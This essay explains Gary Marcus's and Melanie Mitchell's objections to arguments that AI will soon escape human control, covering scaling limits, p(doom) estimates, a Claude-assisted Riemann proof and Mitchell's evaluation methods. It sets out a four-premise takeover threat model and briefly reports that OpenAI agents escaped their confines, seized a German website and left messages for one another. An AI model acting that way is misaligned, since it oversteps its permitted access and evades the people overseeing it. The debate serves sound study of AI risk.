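# Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell on whether current AI could escape human control

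## The two critics and the argument they dispute

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, are prominent critics of the belief that artificial intelligence will soon match human intelligence. For related reasons, both doubt that people are about to lose control of AI. They work separately. Marcus argues from how neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, handle cases unlike those in their training data, while Mitchell argues from how poorly anyone understands intelligence and how hard it is to measure.

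### Terms

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Deep learning means training many-layered networks on data. A training program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this many millions of times. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. ChatGPT runs on LLMs. An agent is an LLM with access to tools, such as a web browser, that works through a task in many steps. Scaling means improving models by using more data, computation and parameters.

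Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and Mitchell thinks the variation matters. In *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 6*, from a Santa Fe Institute podcast she co-hosted, she recalls that the term originally meant movie robots that can do everything people do. She says Google DeepMind narrowed it to cognitive tasks, and OpenAI to economically valuable ones. She suspects that companies will keep changing the definition until some existing system meets it.

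Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. This could happen through a takeover, in which capable AI pursues its own goals and defeats human resistance. People could also lose control without a struggle, by handing machines so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

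### Marcus and Mitchell

Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. He has written about neural networks since a 1992 monograph on language acquisition, and in 1998 he reported that the small networks of the time failed on inputs unlike their training examples. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that human thought relies on abstract rules and variables, which such networks handle badly. He also founded a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, according to Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025). In his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that scaling would not produce AGI. He has since turned increasingly to policy, testifying to the US Senate in 2023 and publishing *Taming Silicon Valley*, a book on regulating the industry, in 2024.

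Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. She did her doctorate with Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and developed Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters. In one of her examples, ABC changes to ABD, and the problem is to change IJK in the same way. A program that applied the change literally could replace the last letter with D and answer IJD. People answer IJL because they see that the last letter moved one step along the alphabet. Mitchell considers this ability to apply an idea to a new situation a hallmark of intelligence. She finished her doctorate in 1990, during one of the slumps called AI winters, and was told to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Her 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" explains why people so often misjudge what AI can do. More recently,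 according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she has described AI as an "alien intelligence" and proposed studying it with methods that psychologists use on babies and animals.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting a takeover has many versions. Most of them need something like these four premises:

1. Current methods, continued, will soon yield AI as capable as people or more so.
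2. Such AI will pursue goals of its own.
3. Those goals may conflict with ours.
4. The AI could defeat attempts to correct it.

A system has a "goal" in this sense if it acts, across many different situations, in ways that bring about the same result. It need not have feelings or consciousness. The word "soon" appears only in premise 1, and removing it makes the argument about a later date but leaves the rest intact.

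The premises form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. Write P(1) for the chance that premise 1 is true, P(2 | 1) for the chance that premise 2 is true if premise 1 is, and so on. The chance that all four hold is then

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3).

Giving each factor a probability of 80% produces a total of about 41%, while giving each 50% produces about 6%. A critic can therefore lower the total a long way without refuting any premise, but doubt about one premise does not bring it to zero. In a comment on Marcus's 2023 essay *p(doom)* (slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity), the researcher Aryeh Englander mentions that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has split the problem into six questions this way.

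The best-known defence of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They hold that sufficiently intelligent AI will develop goals that bring it into conflict with people, and that people would lose. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* puts Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of doom at roughly 95 to 100 percent. An estimate from Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, drew far more attention. In September 2026 he gave a chance of more than 10 percent that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had written that the people building AI believe it could kill all humans by the end of this decade. Marcus reproduces Hubinger's and Coxon's posts in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026).

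These are odds of extinction, which goes a step beyond the four premises because a takeover could leave most people alive. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but agree much less that this would mean human extinction. The distinction matters for judging Marcus because some of his replies address only extinction.

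### Where each critic objects

Marcus mainly disputes premise 1. He does not think that LLMs will lead to AGI, however large they become, and he thinks Coxon is wrong about timing. He does not claim that AGI is impossible. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he calls machine superintelligence "not true yet, though presumably true eventually". He told Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that someone will at some point have a better idea than the LLM, perhaps tomorrow and perhaps in a decade or more. His position therefore allows that a new method could arrive with little warning.

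Marcus's view on premise 2 depends on the period. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be any time soon, but he says he does not know about the more distant future. In the 2023 essay he criticised Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, for assuming that humans would always set the agenda, which LeCun needed to show. He also criticised Yudkowsky for assuming that a superintelligence would dominate us by default.

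Marcus gives little reason to doubt premise 3. At a summit reported in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he said that nobody can really align LLMs, meaning make them act reliably as people intend. Developers tell a model not to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), and it still does. This doesn't endorse the premise, because a system can disregard an instruction without having a goal that conflicts with it. But Marcus cannot answer the takeover argument by pointing to working methods of alignment, because he says there are none.

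Marcus replies to premise 4 that humans are too resilient and too widely spread to be annihilated. He wrote in the boycott essay that if machines tried to take over, we would fight back and might take casualties, but some of us would survive. This is a fair answer to Coxon and Hubinger, who were talking about the death of everyone. It doesn't refute premise 4, because the survivors could still be unable to correct or shut down the machines. Marcus also implies that people could unplug the machines, and that objection does address the premise.

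Mitchell challenges premise 1 on different grounds. She calls intelligence a "suitcase word", a term she borrows from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, because people pack many different abilities into it. If intelligence is not one quantity that a system can have more or less of, then phrases like "human-level" and "smarter than us" are less clear than they look, and a forecast of when AI will reach that level has no definite target. According to Quanta Magazine, she also argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. If she is right, current measurements could hide an AI's abilities just as easily as exaggerate them.

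Mitchell objects to premises 2 and 3 together. In the usual illustration, someone asks a superintelligent machine to fix climate change, and it concludes that humans are the cause and starts killing them. Mitchell finds this close to incoherent. A machine that surpassed people in everything would also surpass them in understanding other minds, so it would know that nobody who asked for a stable climate wanted people killed. She also doubts that anyone would give such a machine the whole world's resources and tell it to do as it liked. People who worry about the scenario have told her that the machine would understand but not care, since it would be maximising a reward. In the Santa Fe Institute interview, she replies that she does not think intelligence works that way or could. She adds that it is all speculation at present, and she allows that it is possible.

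Mitchell's statements about whether AGI is possible are more guarded than Marcus's. In the same interview, she said that machines with vast, almost infinite amounts of data and computing power "could come close" to what people know through living in the world, though she called this an unsustainable way to get there. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she said that she did not think LLMs "yet" had the world models needed to deal with novelty. (A world model is an internal picture of how things work, which lets a system predict what will happen.) She also said she was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body. In these remarks she does not predict that AGI will come or claim that it can't.

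### Takeover and unreliability

Marcus separates the danger of AI takeover from the danger of unreliable AI, which public debate often conflates. Unreliable AI can make unpredictable errors or disregard instructions, and so do harm without any plan to gain power. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in March 2023, he contrasted the risk of superintelligent machines beyond our control with the risk of mediocre AI that is unreliable and widely deployed. He argued that the danger depends more on power than on intelligence, and that power usually comes from access, so a single fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

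The takeover argument implies that more capable AI systems are more dangerous, but if harm comes from blunders, they might be safer. Marcus has said that he worries less about an AI smart enough to catch its own errors than about mediocre AI in charge of military strategy or hiring. But more capable systems would be safer only if they were also more reliable and people did not respond by giving them more access, which he thinks people are doing.

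Marcus attributes the unreliability to the core of the technology. An LLM computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce different results. A conventional route planner follows fixed steps. Marcus points out that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website or broken out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment for tests). He wants developers to make determinism their central aim. His diagnosis is only partly convincing. Developers can set an LLM to always choose the most likely next piece of text, and it will then make the same mistakes every time. Conventional software can also run out of control. Mitchell's example of machines doing unintended things is the stock market "flash crash", which automated trading programs caused long before ChatGPT.

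Marcus does not consider unreliability the lesser danger. His 2023 essay defines a catastrophe as an event that kills one percent or more of the population, which today would mean over 80 million people, and he considers such an event far more likely than extinction. In one of his scenarios, criminals who have bet against the stock market use AI to shut down the American power grid, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into war. In September 2026 he described his position as a low p(doom) and a high "p(dystopia)", and called for a pause. The same month, in *Pause OpenAI, now* (2026), he put the chance of a major cyber incident attributable to OpenAI within twelve months at well over 50%. By October he wanted companies to withdraw AI agents with internet access from the market, "just like a car with defective brakes", as he wrote in *We must recall open-ended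 AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026).

Mitchell is less alarmed in tone, and she told Riley that she is no "AI hater". But she thinks AI already does harm, including through scams that use cloned voices, fake nude images of real women, and search results full of machine-written falsehoods. She also shares a fear that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum voiced in the 1960s and 1970s, that people would take these systems for something like persons, trust them too much and give up control to them. People could lose control in this way even if the machines were not hostile.

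The two dangers are sometimes hard to tell apart. In the September post, Marcus cites a report that OpenAI agents had escaped their confines and seized a website in Germany, where they left messages for one another. He treats the episode as proof that the software is dangerous and the company careless. Someone who accepts premise 2 could see it as an early case of AI pursuing goals that nobody gave it. Mitchell objects to words like "devious" and "scheming" for such behaviour, and the facts can be described without them. Choosing between these readings would require knowing whether the agents kept working toward the same goal when circumstances changed, or reached it once by accident.

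## Marcus on why scaling will not produce general intelligence

Marcus's case against premise 1 goes back to a small experiment from 1998. He trained neural networks to copy numbers using only even numbers, then tested them on odd ones. He told Hoffmann that the networks could copy some even numbers they had never seen but systematically failed on odd numbers. He thinks LLMs have the same weakness and that more data will not fix it.

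### The even-number experiment

The numbers were in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1. With four digits, 6 is 0110, 7 is 0111 and 10 is 1010. Even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers in 1. A network that copies four-digit numbers has four inputs and four outputs, one for each digit, with a layer of units between them. Each output is a value between 0 and 1.

After each example, the training program adjusts every weight that leads into an output. In a common version of the rule,

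change in weight = η × (t − o) × h.

Here t is the correct digit, o is the network's output, h is the value at the other end of the weight, and η is a small positive number that sets the step size. If all the examples are even, t for the last digit is always 0. Since o is above 0, the bracket is always negative, so each step lowers the weights and the last output moves towards 0 whatever the input. The weights leading out of the last input never change, because the program multiplies each adjustment by the value of that input, which is also always 0. The network therefore never learns what to do with a 1 in last place. Given 7 (0111), it will typically answer 6 (0110).

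The other three outputs have learned to copy, but that doesn't help the fourth, which has its own weights. A conventional program would use a rule with a variable, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number it is given. The rule doesn't refer to particular digits, so it works for odd numbers too. Marcus describes this as the difference between interpolation, filling gaps between known examples, and extrapolation, going beyond them. Children can extrapolate early. Marcus's *Deep Learning*, a late-2017 survey of the method's weaknesses, cites his own finding that seven-month-old infants pick up abstract, language-like rules from two minutes of examples.

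The experiment proves less than it seems to. "Copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fit the even examples equally well, so the network's answer is consistent with its training data. People prefer the first rule because they bring expectations to the task, and engineers can build similar expectations into a network. Marcus's survey describes one way to do this, convolution, which makes a network treat an object the same wherever it appears in an image. A network that used the same copying weights for every digit would pass his test. LLMs apply the same weights at every position in a text, and they can easily copy odd numbers.

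Marcus's argument about LLMs therefore depends on finding the same pattern in harder tasks. His survey cites a language test in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang had sixteen models answer questions about short passages. When they inserted one irrelevant sentence into each passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus told Hoffmann that a 2024 paper by six Apple researchers had found much the same in newer models, which did well near their training data and broke down far from it. He also mentioned river-crossing puzzles, to which LLMs gave answers that resembled the right one but contained absurd steps. These results show that a model can look as if it has learned a rule when it has learned something narrower. In 2022, Marcus took up the separate question of whether larger models would narrow the gap.

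### The 2022 essay

Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) opens with a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. By 2022, Marcus wrote, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. He concluded that it works best when rough results will do, as in tagging photos, and is risky when an error on one unusual case can kill someone. In his example, a Tesla failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road.

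He then turned to scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. The error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. In their data, error fell roughly in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size cut the error by about 5%.

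Marcus objected that scaling laws are observations and could stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He also objected that they track word prediction, which he did not accept as a measure of comprehension. He cited a DeepMind study in which larger models made faltering progress on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper in which larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

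Supporters of scaling reply that prediction can require comprehension. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel, in which a model has to work out who committed the crime before it can predict the name on the last page. This is a good answer to the claim that prediction has nothing to do with understanding. But words that require comprehension to predict are rare, and a model's average performance over all words can improve a great deal while its performance on these barely improves, so we can't tell from the scaling laws alone whether larger models understand more.

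Marcus's best evidence for an alternative came from a 2021 contest to build programs that play NetHack. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so a player can't succeed by memorising a map. A purely symbolic program, which followed explicit rules, beat the best deep learning entries by a score of 3 to 1. The result shows that rules are valuable when people know enough about a task to write them down, but not how to get rules for tasks that nobody can describe so fully. Marcus also conceded that symbolic programs had done badly at recognising images and speech.

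Marcus argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or programs. One of his examples is AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Its neural networks estimated which moves were promising, and a conventional search program worked through the sequences that could follow. Marcus argued that hybrids could use the large body of human knowledge already in symbolic form, do arithmetic reliably, and be easier to inspect and verify.

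### Diminishing returns

In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus graded his earlier essay and marked almost every claim "still true". He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" and said he might soften the essay's title slightly, but held that scaling had not solved any of the problems he had listed. He graded some claims generously, writing that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

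When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus took it as further confirmation of his view. He thought the model was overhyped and only modestly better than its predecessors, and he pointed out that it still made elementary errors. He connected these errors to an Arizona State University study in which small language models trained to reason in steps failed on problems unlike their training examples. He saw this as the same weakness he had found in 1998.

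GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a leap, but one product launch is weak evidence about a trend, and progress has since sped up. On 5 November 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, but it was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment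 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Even the lowest of these figures is an acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with diminishing returns. It conflicts less with Marcus's narrower claim about scaling, because METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research, so the speed-up may come more from better methods than from bigger models. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

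### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking result came two weeks later, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's LLM. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it for outsiders as a claim about how many prime numbers there are up to a number n. The count is very close to what you would get if each whole number x had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, with an error of not much more than √n.

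Few people expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasts on the site Metaculus put a proof at about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date.

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, which must accept every proof (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026). Within a day, volunteers had compiled the code and run it through the kernel and several independent checkers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

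Marcus replied on 22 November. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AGI had arrived. He argued that:

- the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and current AI could not have found it alone;
- it depended on Lean, a symbolic system, and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing;
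- a computer can check a proof, whereas answers in most other fields are much harder to verify.

He compared the feat with the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, over Garry Kasparov. He wrote that Deep Blue's win was a triumph of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

Alpöge's account supports the first point up to a late stage of the work. Borretti (2026), in *Re: Riemann*, quotes him as saying that he had secretly planned to attack the problem since his student days and had tried to learn every tool it might need. He chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says Claude then amazed him tens of times and gives an example from the proof, which uses a chain of theta lifts to carry information from one family of highly symmetrical functions to another. For a sum of length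 X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Other results needed less help. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that the Riemann proof seems to have required its human guide's expertise, "unlike other recent AI-powered results". Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI obtained most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt each. Marcus is probably right that Claude could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis unaided in November 2026, but that doesn't mean new mathematics always requires human guidance.

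Marcus's remark that the proof had introduced no new techniques was premature. Alpöge calls one of the two ideas "new and shocking", though other mathematicians had hardly begun to study it. Marcus also objected to the proof's length, which he gave as 250,000 pages. Three days after his post, a team at Anthropic working with Claude released a version in about 76,000 lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked that version and found no errors. Understanding the proof is taking longer, and Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still leaves thirteen of the proof's steps as unproved assumptions.

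The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about law or cooking. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) prefers a comparison with "Move 37", a move by AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. We can't infer from either analogy how far the methods will carry over to other fields.

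Verification is Marcus's strongest point. Lean can reject a false step at once, so a model can keep trying without a person checking each attempt. Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retracting, while several without one had. That is good evidence for Marcus's long-held view that symbolic checks make neural networks more reliable. But other fields have such tests too. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. METR's estimate fits that view. If AI research can be tested this way, the limit Marcus describes gives little reason to expect slow progress.

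### Does an LLM with tools count as neurosymbolic?

Marcus can say that Claude and Lean together form a neurosymbolic system, and that their success vindicates him. He has used the term broadly before. In the 2024 review, he credited retrieval-augmented generation with importing symbolic techniques. In this method, a program looks up documents and adds them to an LLM's prompt.

This defence creates a problem for Marcus, who has held both that neural networks alone will not reach AGI and that AGI is not close. The first claim supported the second as long as the industry was neglecting hybrids, and he told Hoffmann that LLMs were getting all the investment, with "no oxygen left for anything else". But if an LLM that uses Lean is a hybrid, so is one that writes and runs computer programs, as agents now routinely do. In that case, the industry is quickly building what he recommended. If an LLM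 that uses Lean isn't a hybrid, he can't credit the proof to neurosymbolic AI. Either way, his claim about architecture supports his doubts about timing less than it did in 2022.

Marcus can reply with what he told Hoffmann, that joining neural networks to classical AI would not be enough to produce a system that could observe something and build a structured representation of how it works. On this view, world models are the missing part, and a program that checks proofs does not supply them. This position is coherent, and success in mathematics does little to refute it, but it needs its own test, such as the puzzles Mitchell uses to study abstraction. Otherwise Marcus could attribute every success to the symbolic part of a system and every failure to the neural part, and no result would count against his position.

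### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has at least committed himself to one test with a deadline. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about the characters' motives.
2. Read a new novel and answer similar questions.
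3. Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or from talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement.
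8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above about 91%.

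The evidence is strongest on task 10. In August 2026 Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, building on the published mathematics. People sometimes commented on priorities, but they wrote none of the mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Task 10 covers "arbitrary" proofs, which is broader than a single theorem, but this was one of the hardest cases anyone could have chosen.

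Task 9 is less clear. The Riemann hypothesis is surely important enough, if the judges accept mathematics as science, but Alpöge was heavily involved. Earlier in 2026 Claude had made a much smaller discovery on a related problem with less direction, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product of a request to prove the hypothesis itself. The Lean proofs are also slightly relevant to task 6, since they are error-free code of far more than 10,000 lines. But they started from an exact mathematical statement, which is much more precise than a non-expert's plain-language description of an app.

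The mathematical results do not bear directly on the other seven tasks. Brundage can miss only two of the ten, so even if the judges grant him tasks 6, 9 and 10, he still needs five of the other seven. Two of the seven require prize-worthy writing, and the film task resembles the "comprehension challenge" that Marcus proposed in 2014 and still considered beyond AI when he spoke to Hoffmann.

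## Mitchell on why AI abilities are easy to misjudge

Marcus and Brundage needed a panel of judges because people can disagree about whether a machine has really done a task. Mitchell thinks this problem affects the whole field. In her view, researchers' forecasts go wrong because they have poor tools for judging what an AI system can do, and the words they use for its abilities make it even harder to judge.

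### Four fallacies

Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) begins with failed predictions about driverless cars. In 2015 the Guardian told its readers that they would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and Business Insider expected ten million self-driving cars on the road by that year. Mitchell attributes such mistakes to four fallacies.

One mistake is to believe that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Commentators said this of Deep Blue, of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and of GPT-3, an early LLM. Mitchell cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A forecaster who makes this mistake assumes that early progress will continue at the same pace, without knowing whether the same approach can go further. Mitchell thinks the unexpected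 obstacle to further progress has usually been common sense, the everyday knowledge that helps people cope with new situations.

Mitchell has been right about the timing of driverless cars. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. It took years to add San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities, and its cars drive only in areas the company has chosen. But Waymo's engineers got cars through city traffic without first giving computers general common sense, so a problem that seems to require humanlike intelligence may only require a lot of work on one task.

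Another fallacy is to assume that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of the most challenging domains. Mitchell asks for whom, and cites Marcus's suggestion that charades is much harder for AI, since a player has to act, use language and guess what others are thinking. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it now or soon. But people can also see within a second that a friend is upset. Forecasts like Ng's are too early because people overlook how hard the things they do without effort are.

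Mitchell still relies on this point. In July 2026 she told Quanta Magazine that people see pure mathematics as the most exalted display of intelligence, "yet we know that hard things are easier for machines". The Riemann proof four months later fits that remark, but forecasters can't use it to predict which hard things machines will do next.

The words used to describe AI also mislead people. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the phrase "wishful mnemonics" for programmers' habit of naming parts of a program after abilities they hope it has, such as UNDERSTAND. Mitchell extends his complaint to words like "learn" and "read", and to the names of tests. When machines beat the human score on tests with names like the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", CNN Business announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only a narrow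 version of the skill, but anyone who believed the announcement would expect machines to take over every job that depends on reading.

The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. This belief makes it seem that we can forecast AI by predicting when hardware will be good enough. Joe Carlsmith, for example, estimated that 10^15 arithmetic operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. Hinton noted that the brain has trillions of connections while the largest networks then had billions, and said he was sure the hardware people would fix that. Mitchell replies that psychologists and neuroscientists have found close links between thought and the body. Much abstract language, they find, is based on physical metaphors. She also uses this research to question whether intelligence can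 be separated from values and common sense. If she is right, knowing when computers will match the brain's speed doesn't help much in predicting when they will match its abilities.

This part of her case has held up less well than the rest. LLMs have no bodies, yet Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she "never would've dreamed" of getting this far by training models on huge amounts of human language and images. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, published in June 2026, she still lists a body, curiosity and caring about consequences among the things that set people apart from LLMs. She also grants that text captures an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. Having a body may therefore be how people acquire common sense, but not the only way to acquire it.

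### What it would mean to understand

If "understand" is often a wishful mnemonic, the question is when the word would be justified. Mitchell and David Krakauer, her colleague at the Santa Fe Institute, set out the arguments on both sides in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), which appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2023.

People who think LLMs understand language point to their fluent writing and to test scores that rise as the models grow. Their opponents say that predicting words teaches a model the form of language without its meaning. They argue that a person knows what "tickle" means from having been tickled, while an LLM can only connect the word to other words. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and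 49% disagreed.

Mitchell and Krakauer show why test scores can't settle the matter. An LLM called BERT came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. In one item, the argument was that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the right to vote for life, and the model had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Researchers noticed that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they rewrote the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than random guessing. Machine learning researchers call relying on such clues shortcut learning.

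Mitchell and Krakauer say human understanding rests on concepts, which they describe as mental models of things, situations and oneself that include what causes what. These models need little data and let people predict what would happen if circumstances were different, test ideas by acting on the world, and explain their reasoning. They compare the growth of understanding to the history of astronomy, in which Ptolemy described the planets' paths with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the motion by gravity. In 2022 they thought LLMs showed only limited signs of these abilities. They left open whether larger LLMs would develop humanlike concepts or reach equivalent results from statistics alone.

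### Clever Hans and the six principles

Psychologists faced a similar problem over a century ago. Clever Hans was a German horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. Observers suspected a trick by his trainer, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and in 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans was watching for tiny changes in the questioner's expression when his taps reached the right number. Questioners made these changes unintentionally, and even Pfungst couldn't suppress his own.

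Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a major machine learning meeting. She draws six principles from research on animals and babies:

1. Notice your own tendency to see human qualities in animals and machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments that could reveal another explanation.
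3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability survives changes that should not matter.
4. Find out how the system reaches its answers.
5. Distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability.
6. Study errors, and take negative results seriously.

Pfungst followed the second principle, and AI researchers have run similar checks. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams very well. When researchers removed the diagrams, it could still work out the answers from the wording of the questions.

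Mitchell wants such checks to continue after the first surprising result. A 2007 study reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene, and found that babies preferred whichever scene included bouncing. The first team responded with new experiments. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more babies and found no significant preference. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this kind of argument, partly because conferences reward novelty.

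### Altered alphabets

The letter puzzles that Mitchell once used in Copycat show how to vary a test. In one puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change ijk in the same way. A solver can reach ijl by seeing abc as consecutive letters, describing the change as "replace the last letter with the next one", and finding the letter after k. An LLM may do all of this, or it may produce ijl only because it was trained on so many alphabetical strings that ijl is a likely output. The answer is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which process the LLM used.

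Now suppose that e and m swap places, so that the alphabet runs a b c d m f g h i j k l e n and so on. If abc becomes abd, then jkl should become jke, because e now follows l. Answering from memory of the usual alphabet would give jkm.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to about 260 people and three OpenAI models. They rearranged up to twenty letters of the alphabet, and in some versions replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. The models did worse when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols, while people did about equally well on every alphabet. The difference between people and models shrank on harder puzzles. On those that combined three further complications, people scored only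 26% and GPT-4 about 20%.

Lewis and Mitchell found a similar weakness in number puzzles, where the solver fills a blank in a grid. With the blank in its usual corner, GPT-4 scored 81% and people scored 72%. When the researchers moved the blank, GPT-4 dropped to 48% and people scored 77%. Testing only the usual layout would have suggested that GPT-4 was the better reasoner.

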